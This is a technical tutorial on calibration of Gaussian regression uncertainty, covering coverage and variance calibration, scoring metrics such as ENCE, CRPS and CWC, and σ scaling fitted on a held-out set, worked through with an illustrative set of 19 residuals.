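# Recalibrating Gaussian predictive intervals with a held-out set

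## Gaussian predictive intervals and what it means for them to be calibrated

Regression is the task of predicting a number from an input, such as a child's age from an image of the hand or a molecule's energy from its structure. Many regression models output a probability distribution over the possible answers rather than a single best guess. The distribution is most often a Gaussian (the bell curve), and a user can read off an interval that should contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The stated probability is often wrong. Intervals stated at 90% may contain the true value only half the time, or nearly always, and a doctor who trusts the 90% will misjudge the risk.

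Recalibration corrects miscalibrated intervals after training. It compares the model's intervals with outcomes that were not used in training, and widens or narrows them accordingly. Many papers use the word "calibration" both for this correction and for the property it aims at. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) criticise this as confusing in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, and use "calibration" only for the property and "recalibration" for the correction.

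### From a mean and a standard deviation to an interval

For each input x, a Gaussian regression model predicts a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2021), for example, replaces the last layer of standard image networks with two layers, one for the mean and one for the variance. Since σ depends on x, the model can give a blurred scan a wider distribution than a clear one.

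Suppose the outcome y really does follow the predicted Gaussian. Then y lies within c standard deviations of the mean with probability 2Φ(c) − 1, where Φ(c) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls at or below c. Setting this to 0.90 gives c = 1.645, and setting it to 0.95 gives c = 1.960. The interval is

μ(x) ± cσ(x)

If a network predicts a bone age of 120 months with a standard deviation of 8, its 90% interval runs from 106.8 to 133.2 months and its 95% interval from 104.3 to 135.7.

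The standardised residual, z = (y − μ(x)) / σ(x), measures the error in units of the predicted standard deviation, which puts predictions for different inputs on a common scale. If the model predicts a child's bone age as 120 months with a standard deviation of 8, and the true value is 136 months, then z = 16/8 = 2.0. The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the predicted cumulative probability at the observed outcome, which for a Gaussian equals Φ(z). Here it is 0.977, so the model placed 97.7% of its probability below the value that occurred. An outcome falls inside the 90% interval exactly when |z| is at most 1.645 or, equivalently, when the PIT lies between 0.05 and 0.95.

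Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. Marginal coverage is the average over all inputs, while conditional coverage is the coverage at one particular input and is much harder to achieve. A model is called overconfident if its 90% intervals contain clearly less than 90% of outcomes, and underconfident if they contain clearly more.

Now take a calibration set of 19 points, that is, 19 labelled examples that nobody used in training. In order of size, their absolute standardised residuals are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.4 and 5.0. The signs alternate from plus, so the values of z are +0.1, −0.2, +0.3 and so on up to +5.0. Twelve of the 19 lie within 1.645, so the model's 90% interval has a coverage of 63%. The other levels look no better:

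| Stated level | c | Points inside, of 19 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.674 | 5 | 26% |
| 80% | 1.282 | 9 | 47% |
| 90% | 1.645 | 12 | 63% |
| 95% | 1.960 | 13 | 68% |
| 99% | 2.576 | 16 | 84% |

Bad luck is a poor explanation for so few hits. If each outcome had an independent 90% chance of landing inside its interval, fewer than 2 in 1,000 sets of 19 would have 12 or fewer hits. A σ that is too small for most inputs would produce this pattern. The numbers are made up and will serve as the worked example for each correction method, but the size of the shortfall is realistic. For one of the bone-age networks that Laves and colleagues trained, the 90% interval contained about 50% of the test outcomes.

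### Why the predicted standard deviation comes out too small

Most such networks learn by maximum likelihood. The training algorithm adjusts them until the observed outcomes have the highest possible probability density under the predicted Gaussians, which amounts to minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For one training point this is, up to constants,

log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²

The first term decreases as the Gaussian narrows, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to σ. With μ fixed, the derivative with respect to σ² is 1/σ² − (y − μ)²/σ⁴, which is zero when σ² = (y − μ)², so the best variance for each training point is its own squared error.

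Training fits σ to the errors that μ makes on the training data. Errors on new inputs are larger, because the same procedure has already adjusted μ to the training outcomes, including their noise. As a result, σ is too small for new inputs. Statistics textbooks describe a mild form of this problem, in which the average squared distance of n outcomes from their own mean is on average (n − 1)/n times the true variance. Only one number, the mean, is fitted in that case, while a deep network has millions of fitted parameters.

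In a network large enough to fit every training point exactly, the predicted variance can shrink without limit. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) show in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that as the training errors go to zero, the only term left in the gradient for σ² is proportional to 1/σ². This term pushes the variance down, and pushes harder as the variance gets smaller. They trained such networks on QM9, a data set of molecular properties. For one property, the energy of the lowest unoccupied orbital, the network had an NLL of 212 on test data (lower is better). Multiplying every variance by one constant, fitted on held-out data, reduced the NLL to −2.28. On two tabular data sets, the same correction changed the NLL much less, from 0.679 to 0.546 on California Housing and from 3.43 to 3.38 on Year. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that training on these two data sets stopped before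 the network began to fit the points exactly.

Laves and colleagues found that stopping their network's training at around epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) would have given an unbiased σ but a less accurate predicted mean than longer training did.

Changing the training loss seems to help even less. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tests two modified losses in networks that infer unknown parameters from data. One, the β-NLL, multiplies each NLL term by the predicted variance so that a large variance doesn't slow the learning of the mean; the other trains the mean on squared error. Networks trained with either loss remained overconfident. The β-NLL closed less than a tenth of the gap in test log-likelihood between the standard method and cross-fitting, which fits the variance to errors on data that the mean was not trained on. Both losses still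 fit the variance to errors on the mean's own training data, which is the source of the overconfidence.

Overconfidence is common but not universal. Küppers, Schneider and Haselhoff (2022), in *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection*, found that common object detectors overestimated the uncertainty in an object's position. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) describes models of atomic energies and forces, trained on the NLL, whose correction factors were consistently close to 1, so they needed almost no correction. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, tested networks on 57 tabular data sets and, after allowing for the number of tests, could reject the hypothesis of calibration on 11 of them. The smallest data set has 135 examples, which leaves about 14 for the test,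 so a failure to reject doesn't mean much there. A user needs data to tell which way a given model errs, and by how much.

### Three notions of calibration

If a model's 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes, the model has the right coverage at that level. This is useful but guarantees very little else. All the misses might lie above the intervals, or the same model's 50% intervals might contain 85% of outcomes.

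Probabilistic calibration demands the right frequency at every level at once. For every p between 0 and 1, a share p of outcomes must fall below the predicted p-quantile, which is the value below which the model places probability p. Writing F for the predicted cumulative distribution function, this is

P( F(Y | X) ≤ p ) = p for all p

The condition means that the PIT, F(Y | X), is uniform on [0, 1]. Every central interval then has correct coverage. For example, if 95% of outcomes lie below the 0.95-quantile and 5% lie below the 0.05-quantile, 90% lie in between. The PIT values of the 19 points are far from uniform. Ten are below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with about four expected from a calibrated model.

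Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, use "calibrated" for this property, and Küppers and colleagues use "quantile calibrated". Writers on conformal prediction, a rank-based method for setting intervals, use "calibration" for a guarantee of marginal coverage. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that this guarantee is not directly linked to a uniform PIT.

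Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, object that probabilistic calibration averages over the whole data set, so that errors at different inputs can cancel. They propose variance calibration instead. Among all inputs that receive the same σ, the mean squared error must equal σ²:

E[ (Y − μ(X))² | σ(X) = σ ] = σ² for every σ

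If this holds, z² averages 1. Over the 19 points it averages 3.88.

Neither property implies the other. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) includes a simulation in which the intervals have nearly the right coverage but the variances are not calibrated. A state m is drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the outcome from a Gaussian with mean m and variance 1. A forecaster devised by Hamill observes m, then picks at random one of three wrong forecasts: a mean half a unit too high, a mean half a unit too low, or the right mean with a variance of 1.69. In 10,000 trials, the 50% intervals held 50.9% of outcomes and the 90% intervals held 89.5%. In the long run, the share of outcomes below the p-quantile differs from p by at most 0.0032. But the mean squared error is 1.25 when the forecast variance is 1, and 1 when the forecast variance is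 1.69.

Levi and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the PIT is exactly uniform even though the forecast widths carry no information about the errors. The outcome is standard Gaussian, and the forecast is a Cauchy distribution (a bell shape with very heavy tails) around zero whose width is the absolute value of an independent standard Gaussian draw. The PIT is uniform because the ratio of two independent standard Gaussians has a standard Cauchy distribution.

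Conversely, variance calibration does not guarantee calibrated intervals. For example, if every error is either +1 or −1 and σ is 1 for every input, the mean squared error is 1, as variance calibration requires, but the 90% intervals contain every outcome and the 50% intervals contain none.

According to Küppers and colleagues, variance calibration guarantees probabilistic calibration if the predicted mean is correct at every input and the outcomes are Gaussian around it. Real errors are often not Gaussian. When they plotted the errors of Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, a Cauchy distribution fitted well but a Gaussian fitted poorly.

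A model is distribution calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same predicted distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (2019) proves that this property implies probabilistic calibration and explains why the reverse fails. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) states the same implication, calling the property auto-calibration.

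### Calibrated and of little use

Predicting the overall distribution of outcomes every time satisfies all of these definitions while ignoring the input. A share p of outcomes falls below the p-quantile of their own distribution, so probabilistic calibration holds by construction.

Gneiting and colleagues include such a forecaster in their simulation and call it climatological, after the weather forecaster who predicts the long-run average for the season. It always issues a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, since the state m and the noise each contribute a variance of 1. Its 90% intervals held 90.7% of outcomes, and those of the ideal forecaster, who uses m, held 90.0%. But the climatological intervals were 4.65 wide and the ideal ones 3.29. The climatological forecaster is also variance calibrated, because every forecast has a variance of 2 and the mean squared error is 2. It is even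 distribution calibrated. Yet its coverage depends heavily on the state. Its 90% interval holds 98% of outcomes when m = 0 and about 80% when m = 1.5.

The climatological forecast lacks sharpness, which is the narrowness of the predictive distributions or intervals. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. Sharpness alone is not a merit, as the 19 points show, because intervals that hold 63% are too narrow. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

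### Why the correction needs held-out data, and then a third set

An overfitted network would look well calibrated if we computed z on its training points, because training matched σ to the errors on those points. For the same reason, we can't learn the right correction from them.

Held-out points are informative about new points if they are all exchangeable. A collection of data points is exchangeable if every ordering of them has the same probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, though these are not independent. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) notes that exchangeable points still all share one distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that conformal prediction needs only exchangeability. The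 model depends on the training points but not on the calibration points or new points. So if the calibration and new points are exchangeable, their standardised residuals are too, and the frequency of large ones in the calibration set is reliable evidence about new inputs. This evidence may not be reliable if the new images come from a different scanner.

Checking the recalibrated intervals requires a third set, which Kuleshov and colleagues advise keeping distinct from both the training and the calibration data. Any correction looks good on the data used to fit it, and a flexible one can look perfect. Levi and colleagues point out that remapping the predicted probabilities to the observed frequencies can always reach perfect calibration on the calibration set. With the 19 points, one could widen the intervals until 17 lay inside and correctly report a coverage of 89%, but this would give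 no information about the twentieth point.

Laves and colleagues split their 12,811 bone-age images into 6,811 for training, 2,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing. They fit the correction to σ on the validation images, which they had already used to decide when to stop training, so those images are not entirely held out. Dheur and Ben Taieb split each data set into 65% for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 10% for testing.

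## Measuring calibration and sharpness

Whether a recalibrated model looks better on the test set depends on the score. Some scores measure only calibration, some measure only sharpness, and some combine the two in one number.

### The coverage gap and its sampling error

The simplest score compares stated with observed coverage. For intervals with a stated level of 1 − α, which extend c standard deviations either side of the mean, the gap is

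gap = (1/n) Σ 1{|zᵢ| ≤ c} − (1 − α)

The sum runs over the n test points, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Many papers call the observed coverage PICP, for prediction interval coverage probability. At the 90% level, the gap for the 19 points is −27 percentage points.

Observed coverage varies by chance from one test set to the next. If the true coverage is C and the test points are independent, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, and the standard deviation of the observed coverage is

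√( C(1 − C) / n )

With C = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the standard deviation of the measured coverage is √(0.09/1,000) = 0.0095, or about one percentage point. Around 95% of such test sets will give a coverage between 88.1% and 91.9%, so a result of 89% is no evidence of miscalibration. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many test points. It is 3 percentage points with 100 test points and 8 with 14, the size of the smallest data set that Dheur and Ben Taieb used.

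One can judge a measured coverage by checking whether a confidence interval around it contains the stated level. Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, computes this interval with the Wilson method, which is standard for proportions. For 12 hits out of 19, the interval runs from 39% to 83%, which excludes a stated level of 90%.

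The gap at one level does not show how far the misses lie from the interval, and it can mislead about other levels. Pernot tested 33 sets of predictions for materials properties, whose σ had already been recalibrated. At the 95% level, he could reliably test 23 of the sets, and 18 passed. At one standard deviation, coverage was too high in all 33 sets to be compatible with the 67% target. The errors had heavier tails than a Gaussian. Pernot shows that for many heavy-tailed distributions, the share of outcomes within 1.96 standard deviations stays within half a percentage point of 95%, but the shares within one and three standard deviations do not stay as close to their Gaussian values.

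### Averaging over a grid of levels

The probabilistic calibration error (PCE) checks many levels at once. Let F̂(p) be the share of test points whose PIT is at most p. For M evenly spaced levels p₁, …, p_M,

PCE = (1/M) Σ |pⱼ − F̂(pⱼ)|

*Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (2024) uses 100 levels. Kuleshov and colleagues use squared differences with optional weights. Other papers call this version the calibration score or calibration error.

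Over the nine levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, the 19 points have a PCE of 0.102. This is smaller than the 90% interval's coverage gap of 27 percentage points, partly because the PCE includes the middle levels, where the model is nearly right (47% of outcomes lie below the predicted median), and partly because the coverage gap adds the errors at both ends of the interval. At the 90% level, 16% of outcomes lie below the 0.05-quantile and 21% above the 0.95-quantile, instead of 5% each, so the errors are 11 and 16 percentage points.

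Even a perfectly calibrated model has a nonzero PCE on a finite test set, because the observed shares fluctuate. With 19 test points, its PCE averages about 0.078. Dheur and Ben Taieb therefore plot each network's PCE beside the simulated PCE of a calibrated model.

### Binning by the predicted standard deviation

The scores so far pool all inputs, so errors at different inputs can cancel. Levi and colleagues designed the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) to reduce this problem. It tests variance calibration in three steps:

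1. Sort the test points by σ and divide them into B bins with equal numbers of points.
2. In each bin, compute the root mean variance, RMV = √(mean of σ²), and the root mean squared error, RMSE = √(mean of (y − μ)²).
3. Average the relative differences:

ENCE = (1/B) Σ |RMV_b − RMSE_b| / RMV_b

An ENCE of 0.10 means that σ is typically off by about 10% in each bin. The uncertainty calibration error (UCE) of Laves and colleagues instead uses bins of equal width in the predicted variance, weights each by its number of points n_b, and compares squares:

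UCE = Σ (n_b/n) |MSE_b − MV_b|

Here MSE is the mean squared error and MV the mean variance. The UCE is not normalised, so bins with large variances dominate it. For example, one bin might have an RMV of 2 and an RMSE of 3, and another an RMV of 20 and an RMSE of 21. The RMSE is 50% larger than the RMV in the first bin and 5% larger in the second, but before weighting the bins contribute 5 and 41 to the UCE.

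Both scores depend only on the size of squared errors, not on their distribution, so both are zero in the earlier example where every error is +1 or −1 and σ is always 1. Errors can also cancel between inputs that share a bin.

### Why a calibration score rewards uninformative forecasts

In the long run, the climatological forecaster of section 1 gets a perfect PCE and a perfect ENCE. A σ unrelated to the errors can also give a good PCE. Levi and colleagues drew σ at random between 1 and 10 for each point of a synthetic problem, then applied quantile recalibration, which remaps predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. The predicted and observed frequencies then matched almost perfectly, though σ still carried no information. Their binned comparison of RMV with RMSE revealed the problem.

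Sharpness can be reported alongside calibration as the mean interval width, (1/n) Σ 2cσᵢ, which is useful for comparing models whose coverage is about equal. Levi and colleagues add the coefficient of variation of σ, which is the standard deviation of the predicted σ values divided by their mean. A constant σ gives zero, and they argue that a high value is desirable. But neither measure uses the observed outcomes, so even random σ values can have a high coefficient of variation. If the noise is constant, the correct coefficient is zero.

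The other remedy is a proper score. A score S(F, y) assigns a number to a forecast distribution F and an outcome y, and here lower is better. It is proper if no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution of y, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Under a strictly proper score, the best forecast at each input x is the true distribution of y at that x. Ignoring an informative x therefore worsens the average score, even if the forecasts are well calibrated. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) calls proper scores critical for ranking forecasts.

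The negative log-likelihood of section 1 is strictly proper. For Gaussian forecasts, with its constants restored, its average over the test set is

NLL = (1/n) Σ ½ [ zᵢ² + ln σᵢ² + ln 2π ]

The value has no natural zero and depends on the units. Measuring bone age in years instead of months lowers it by ln 12 = 2.48 without any change in the model.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the squared distance between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

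CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt

For a Gaussian forecast it equals

σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. It has the units of y and reduces to the absolute error if the forecast is a single number. For large errors it grows in proportion to |z|, whereas the NLL grows with z². With σ = 1, moving from z = 1 to z = 5 raises the CRPS from 0.60 to 4.44 and the NLL from 1.42 to 13.4. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) describes the practical problem with the logarithmic score, of which the NLL is the negative. An influenza forecasting challenge cut the score off at −10 so that a single bad forecast could not ruin the total, but the truncated score is no longer proper.

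The interval score judges only an interval from l to u with stated level 1 − α. It is the width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses:

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y)·1{y < l} + (2/α)(y − u)·1{y > u}

The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Raising u by a small δ adds δ to the width and reduces the penalty by (2/α)δ whenever the outcome lies above u. The expected score changes by δ[1 − (2/α)P(Y > u)], which is zero when P(Y > u) = α/2. The best upper end is therefore the true (1 − α/2)-quantile, and by the same argument the best lower end is the true α/2-quantile. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) explains that the CRPS combines the errors in the predicted quantiles at all levels, while the interval score combines them only at these two.

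Suppose σ = 1 for all 19 points. The 90% intervals are then 3.29 wide, and the penalties for the seven misses add an average of 8.72 per point, for a score of 12.0. Extending every interval to 3.4 on either side of its mean would lower the score to 8.5, the lowest possible on these points with a common half-width.

Applied to the three forecasters from the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the scores give these long-run averages, which follow from the formulas:

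| Score | Ideal | Hamill's | Climatological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% |
| PCE | 0 | below 0.004 | 0 |
| ENCE | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Coefficient of variation of σ | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Mean width of 90% intervals | 3.29 | 3.62 | 4.65 |
| NLL | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| CRPS | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Interval score at 90% | 4.13 | 4.61 | 5.83 |

Coverage and PCE barely distinguish the three forecasters. ENCE penalizes Hamill's forecaster but gives the climatological one a perfect score. All three proper scores rank the ideal forecaster first, Hamill's second and the climatological one last. Hamill's forecaster uses the state m imperfectly, while the climatological one is calibrated but ignores m. However, a proper score combines several causes in one number. A CRPS of 0.80 could come from a poor mean, a wrong σ or noisy outcomes, and the lowest achievable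 value is unknown for real data.

### The number of bins and heavy tails

For a well-calibrated model, the ENCE depends mostly on the number of bins. Suppose each bin holds k points with Gaussian errors. By chance alone, the RMSE of a bin deviates from its true value by about 1/√(πk), on average and in relative terms. With n points in B bins, k = n/B, so a perfectly calibrated model has

ENCE ≈ √( B / (πn) )

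For 1,000 points in 10 bins this is 0.056. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, found the same square-root growth in simulations, with an ENCE of about 5% for 5,000 calibrated points in 36 bins. When the miscalibration is large, the ENCE hardly depends on the number of bins, as long as there are few of them. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare when the models are close to calibrated.

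Pernot's solution is to compute the ENCE for several numbers of bins B, fit a straight line against √B, and test whether its intercept is zero. On 13,885 molecular energies from QM9, the ENCE was about 5% with 15 bins, and the fitted intercept was about 2%, small but significantly above zero. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) advises at least 30 points per bin. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) uses 15 bins for every method, which at least keeps the comparison fair.

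When errors have heavy tails, a few large ones can dominate any score built on squares. Among the 19 points, the one with z = 5.0 accounts for a third of the sum of z². Removing it lowers the mean of z² from 3.88 to 2.71, while the coverage of the 90% intervals only rises from 63% to 67%.

*Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) compares two tests of average calibration. One checks whether the RMV equals the RMSE over the whole data set, and the other whether z² averages 1. The tests should agree, but they disagreed on five of nine published data sets from chemistry and materials science. For the QM9 energies, the RMSE was 26% above the RMV, but the mean of z² was 0.97. A few very large σ values can shift the RMV considerably but produce only small z² terms. Pernot recommends the mean of z², though it also fails when the errors themselves have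 very heavy tails. In simulations with 5,000 calibrated points, a test that should have passed 95% of data sets passed only 65% in the most extreme case. Sorting by σ keeps extreme σ values out of most bins, but extreme errors can still distort the ENCE.

Coverage is more robust than the mean of z² because it counts each miss once, whatever its size. Pernot judged 23 of his 33 materials data sets fit for a coverage test at 95%, but only 17 fit for a test of the mean of z².

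### Two comparisons of scores, with different winners

Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 scores on the same predictions. They trained ensembles of five small networks on 16 real data sets of 164 to 34,941 examples and 10 noise-free synthetic ones of 1,000 examples each. They then used each score to rank the data sets from best to worst predicted.

On the real data, the scores fell into two main groups. The NLL, CRPS, interval score and related measures ranked the data sets similarly to one another. The scores based on levels or bins, including the calibration score, also agreed with one another, though the ENCE did so more loosely. The two groups sometimes gave opposite rankings, and one data set was highly reliable on the first group's scores but the worst on the second's. The same groups appeared on the synthetic data, where the ENCE ranked in the opposite direction to most of the other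 scores. Some of this disagreement is expected, because the CRPS and interval score have the units of the outcome and include the error of the mean, so they partly rank data sets by how predictable they are.

Wibbeke and colleagues then applied four recalibration methods to the real data sets, counting a score as changed only if it moved by more than 3%. For nearly every combination of data set and method, at least one score improved while another got worse. An author who reports a single score can therefore usually find one that improved.

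To test the scores, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated calibrated predictions with a known σ and then made them worse in four ways. They multiplied every σ by 0.9, multiplied σ by factors running from 0.9 to 1.1 across the points, multiplied every mean by 0.9, or varied both the mean and σ in opposite directions. The ENCE, UCE and coverage width-based criterion (CWC) detected the changes most consistently. In the last scenario, the other binned or level-based scores improved for about half the data sets, even though the predictions were worse. Detection was least reliable on the two smallest data sets, and they recommend at least 500 to 1,000 points for about 10 bins.

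The CWC combines the observed coverage with the mean interval width W, divided by the range R of the outcomes:

CWC = (W/R) · (1 + 1{coverage < λ} · e^(−η(coverage − λ)))

Here λ is the stated level, 0.95 in this study, and η, usually 50, sets the severity of the penalty. The CWC was the most stable score in the repeated test. Wibbeke and colleagues nevertheless recommend the ENCE for general use, because it has no penalty to choose and covers the whole range of σ instead of a single level.

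The test design favours these two scores, however. If the errors are Gaussian and every σ is 10% too small, the expected CRPS rises by only 0.3% and the interval score at 95% by about 2%, because proper scores are flat near their optimum. Neither reaches the 3% threshold. The ENCE rises from near zero to 0.11, and coverage of the 95% interval falls to 92.2%, which multiplies the CWC by about 4.5. In the scenario with altered means, the simulated predictions are the true values plus noise, so multiplying them by 0.9 reduces the noise as well as adding a bias. The mean squared error falls wherever |y| is below about 4.4σ, so some of the improvements that Wibbeke and colleagues count against the CRPS may be real.

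The CWC also has a defect that a proper score cannot have. Wibbeke and colleagues state that it reaches its best value, zero, when the intervals have zero width, although such intervals contain almost no outcomes. It also doubles as soon as coverage drops just below the stated level, which happens by chance in about half of all test sets for a calibrated model.

Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, instead recommend the calibration error, in the squared form of Kuleshov and colleagues. They compared it with the NLL and two measures of whether larger σ values go with larger errors, using test sets of 8 to 65,536 points. They prefer it because it stabilized with the fewest test points and because a value of zero has a clear meaning.

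The two studies asked different questions. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues did not include the ENCE or the CWC, and did not plant known errors to see which scores would detect them. Stability is useful in a score, but a stable score can still miss a fault. For example, in their own experiment on stereo images, a network estimated the shift of each pixel between two camera views. As they added noise to the images, the average error grew from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels, while the calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.17. Someone choosing between models on the calibration error alone would have picked the network with the noisiest input.

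## Scaling the predicted standard deviation by one factor

The simplest way to recalibrate a Gaussian regression model is to multiply every predicted standard deviation σ(x) by the same number s. An overconfident model needs an s above 1, which widens all its intervals in proportion, and an underconfident one needs an s below 1. Levi and colleagues proposed this as STD scaling in a 2019 preprint, adapting it from temperature scaling, which corrects a classifier by multiplying its final scores by one fitted number before the network turns them into probabilities. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) applied the method to medical images under the name σ scaling in *Well-Calibrated Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning*.

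### Fitting the factor

After scaling, the model predicts a Gaussian with mean μ(x) and standard deviation sσ(x). The best s minimises the NLL on the m calibration points while μ and σ stay as they are. For one point the NLL is, up to a constant, log(sσᵢ) + (yᵢ − μᵢ)²/(2s²σᵢ²). Since log σᵢ does not depend on s, the sum over the calibration set reduces to

L(s) = m log s + Σ zᵢ² / (2s²)

The derivative is m/s − Σ zᵢ²/s³, which is zero when

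s² = (1/m) Σ zᵢ²

L(s) grows without limit as s approaches zero or infinity, so this is the minimum. The factor is the root mean square of the standardised residuals. Levi and colleagues searched for it by gradient descent, but the formula gives it directly. For a new input, the interval is μ(x) ± c·s·σ(x), with the same c as before.

For the 19 calibration points, the squares add up to 73.77, so s² = 3.88 and s = 1.97. Every interval almost doubles in width:

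| Stated level | Half-width before | Half-width after | Points inside before | Points inside after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67σ | 1.33σ | 5 (26%) | 10 (53%) |
| 80% | 1.28σ | 2.53σ | 9 (47%) | 16 (84%) |
| 90% | 1.645σ | 3.24σ | 12 (63%) | 17 (89%) |
| 95% | 1.96σ | 3.86σ | 13 (68%) | 18 (95%) |
| 99% | 2.58σ | 5.08σ | 16 (84%) | 19 (100%) |

The last column is computed from the same points that determined s, so its excellent results don't show how well the intervals will do on new points. The fit also depends heavily on the residual of 5.0. Without it, s would be 1.65 and the 90% half-width would be 2.71σ, so one outcome out of 19 makes every future interval 20% wider.

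The formula is for a one-dimensional target. If the target has d coordinates that share one σ, such as the position of a surgical tool in an image, the first term of L(s) becomes md log s, and s² becomes the average of the squared distance divided by dσ². Laves and colleagues omit the d, so their formula is exact only for their one-dimensional targets.

### What scaling leaves unchanged

Scaling does not change μ(x), so the point predictions are as accurate as before. It also preserves the ratio between any two σ values, so inputs keep the same ranking from most to least certain. A hospital that sends the 10% of scans with the largest σ to a specialist would send the same scans before and after scaling.

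Laves and colleagues discarded the bone-age predictions with the largest σ and found that the mean squared error of the rest fell steadily as they discarded more. With an ensemble of five networks, the error rose at first, which they attribute to the ensemble's poorer calibration. But scaling by a single factor can't change which predictions go first, so the unscaled σ would have given the same error for every share discarded. The advantage must come from how well the network already ranked its inputs before recalibration. Scaling also can't make σ react to unfamiliar inputs. When Laves and colleagues ran a bone-age network on breast-tissue images, the scaled σ rose only slightly.

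Scaling also leaves the predictive distribution a Gaussian centred on the same mean, so it does not correct a bias in μ. Suppose that outcomes lie one σ above the predicted mean on average, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The mean of z² is then 2, which gives s = 1.41 and a 90% half-width of 2.33σ. The intervals contain 90.7% of outcomes, close to the 90% target, but nearly all the misses lie above the interval.

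A version with two parameters gives a little more freedom. Dai, Adhikari and Wen (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning*, describe replacing σ² by

aσ² + b

and choosing a and b to minimise the NLL on the calibration set. With b = 0 this is ordinary scaling, with a = s². A positive b adds the same variance everywhere, which helps most where the model predicts an implausibly tiny σ. There is no simple formula for the best a and b, so one has to search numerically. The 19 standardised residuals are not enough for this, because the fit needs each error and each σ separately. The ranking of inputs survives as long as a is positive, though the relative differences between them shrink if b is positive too. Dai and colleagues point out that this version still assumes a Gaussian, which may not match the data.

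### The guarantee

By construction, the scaled squared residuals (y − μ)²/(s²σ²) average exactly 1 on the calibration set. The guarantee for a new point is weaker. If the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, the expected value of s² over calibration sets equals the expected value of z² for the new point. This holds for any error distribution for which z² has a finite mean.

The average is over ratios of squared error to variance, so the mean squared error need not equal the mean variance. Pernot found that these two checks can disagree on published data sets, so the RMSE can differ from the RMV even when s is close to 1. Variance calibration requires the mean squared error to match the variance at each value of σ, which scaling by s does not guarantee. A model can be overconfident where σ is small and underconfident where it is large, and still have an s of 1.

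Coverage needs a much stronger assumption, namely that the standardised residuals are Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance for all inputs. Even then, the usual multipliers are slightly too small, because s is itself an estimate. Let τ be the true standard deviation of z. For a new point, z/τ is a standard Gaussian variable, while ms²/τ² is an independent sum of m squared standard Gaussians. The ratio z/s therefore follows Student's t distribution with m degrees of freedom, a bell shape with heavier tails than the Gaussian. (The degrees of freedom are m rather than the textbook m − 1 because the calibration set is not used to estimate a mean.)

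For m = 19, the exact 90% multiplier is 1.729 instead of 1.645, so the half-width is 3.41σ instead of 3.24σ. Using 1.645 gives about 88% coverage. The error matters more at high levels. The nominal 99% interval covers about 98%, so it misses nearly twice as often as it should. With 100 calibration points, the nominal 90% interval covers 89.7%, so the correction is hardly worth making.

### When the residuals are not Gaussian

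More calibration data does not help if the shape is wrong. Take residuals with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian, and suppose the calibration set is so large that s is exact. The scaled residuals then have variance 1, and the share of them within c of zero is 1 − exp(−√2·c):

| Stated level | Gaussian multiplier c | Actual coverage | Multiplier needed |
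|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.674 | 61.5% | 0.490 |
| 90% | 1.645 | 90.2% | 1.628 |
| 95% | 1.960 | 93.7% | 2.118 |
| 99% | 2.576 | 97.4% | 3.256 |

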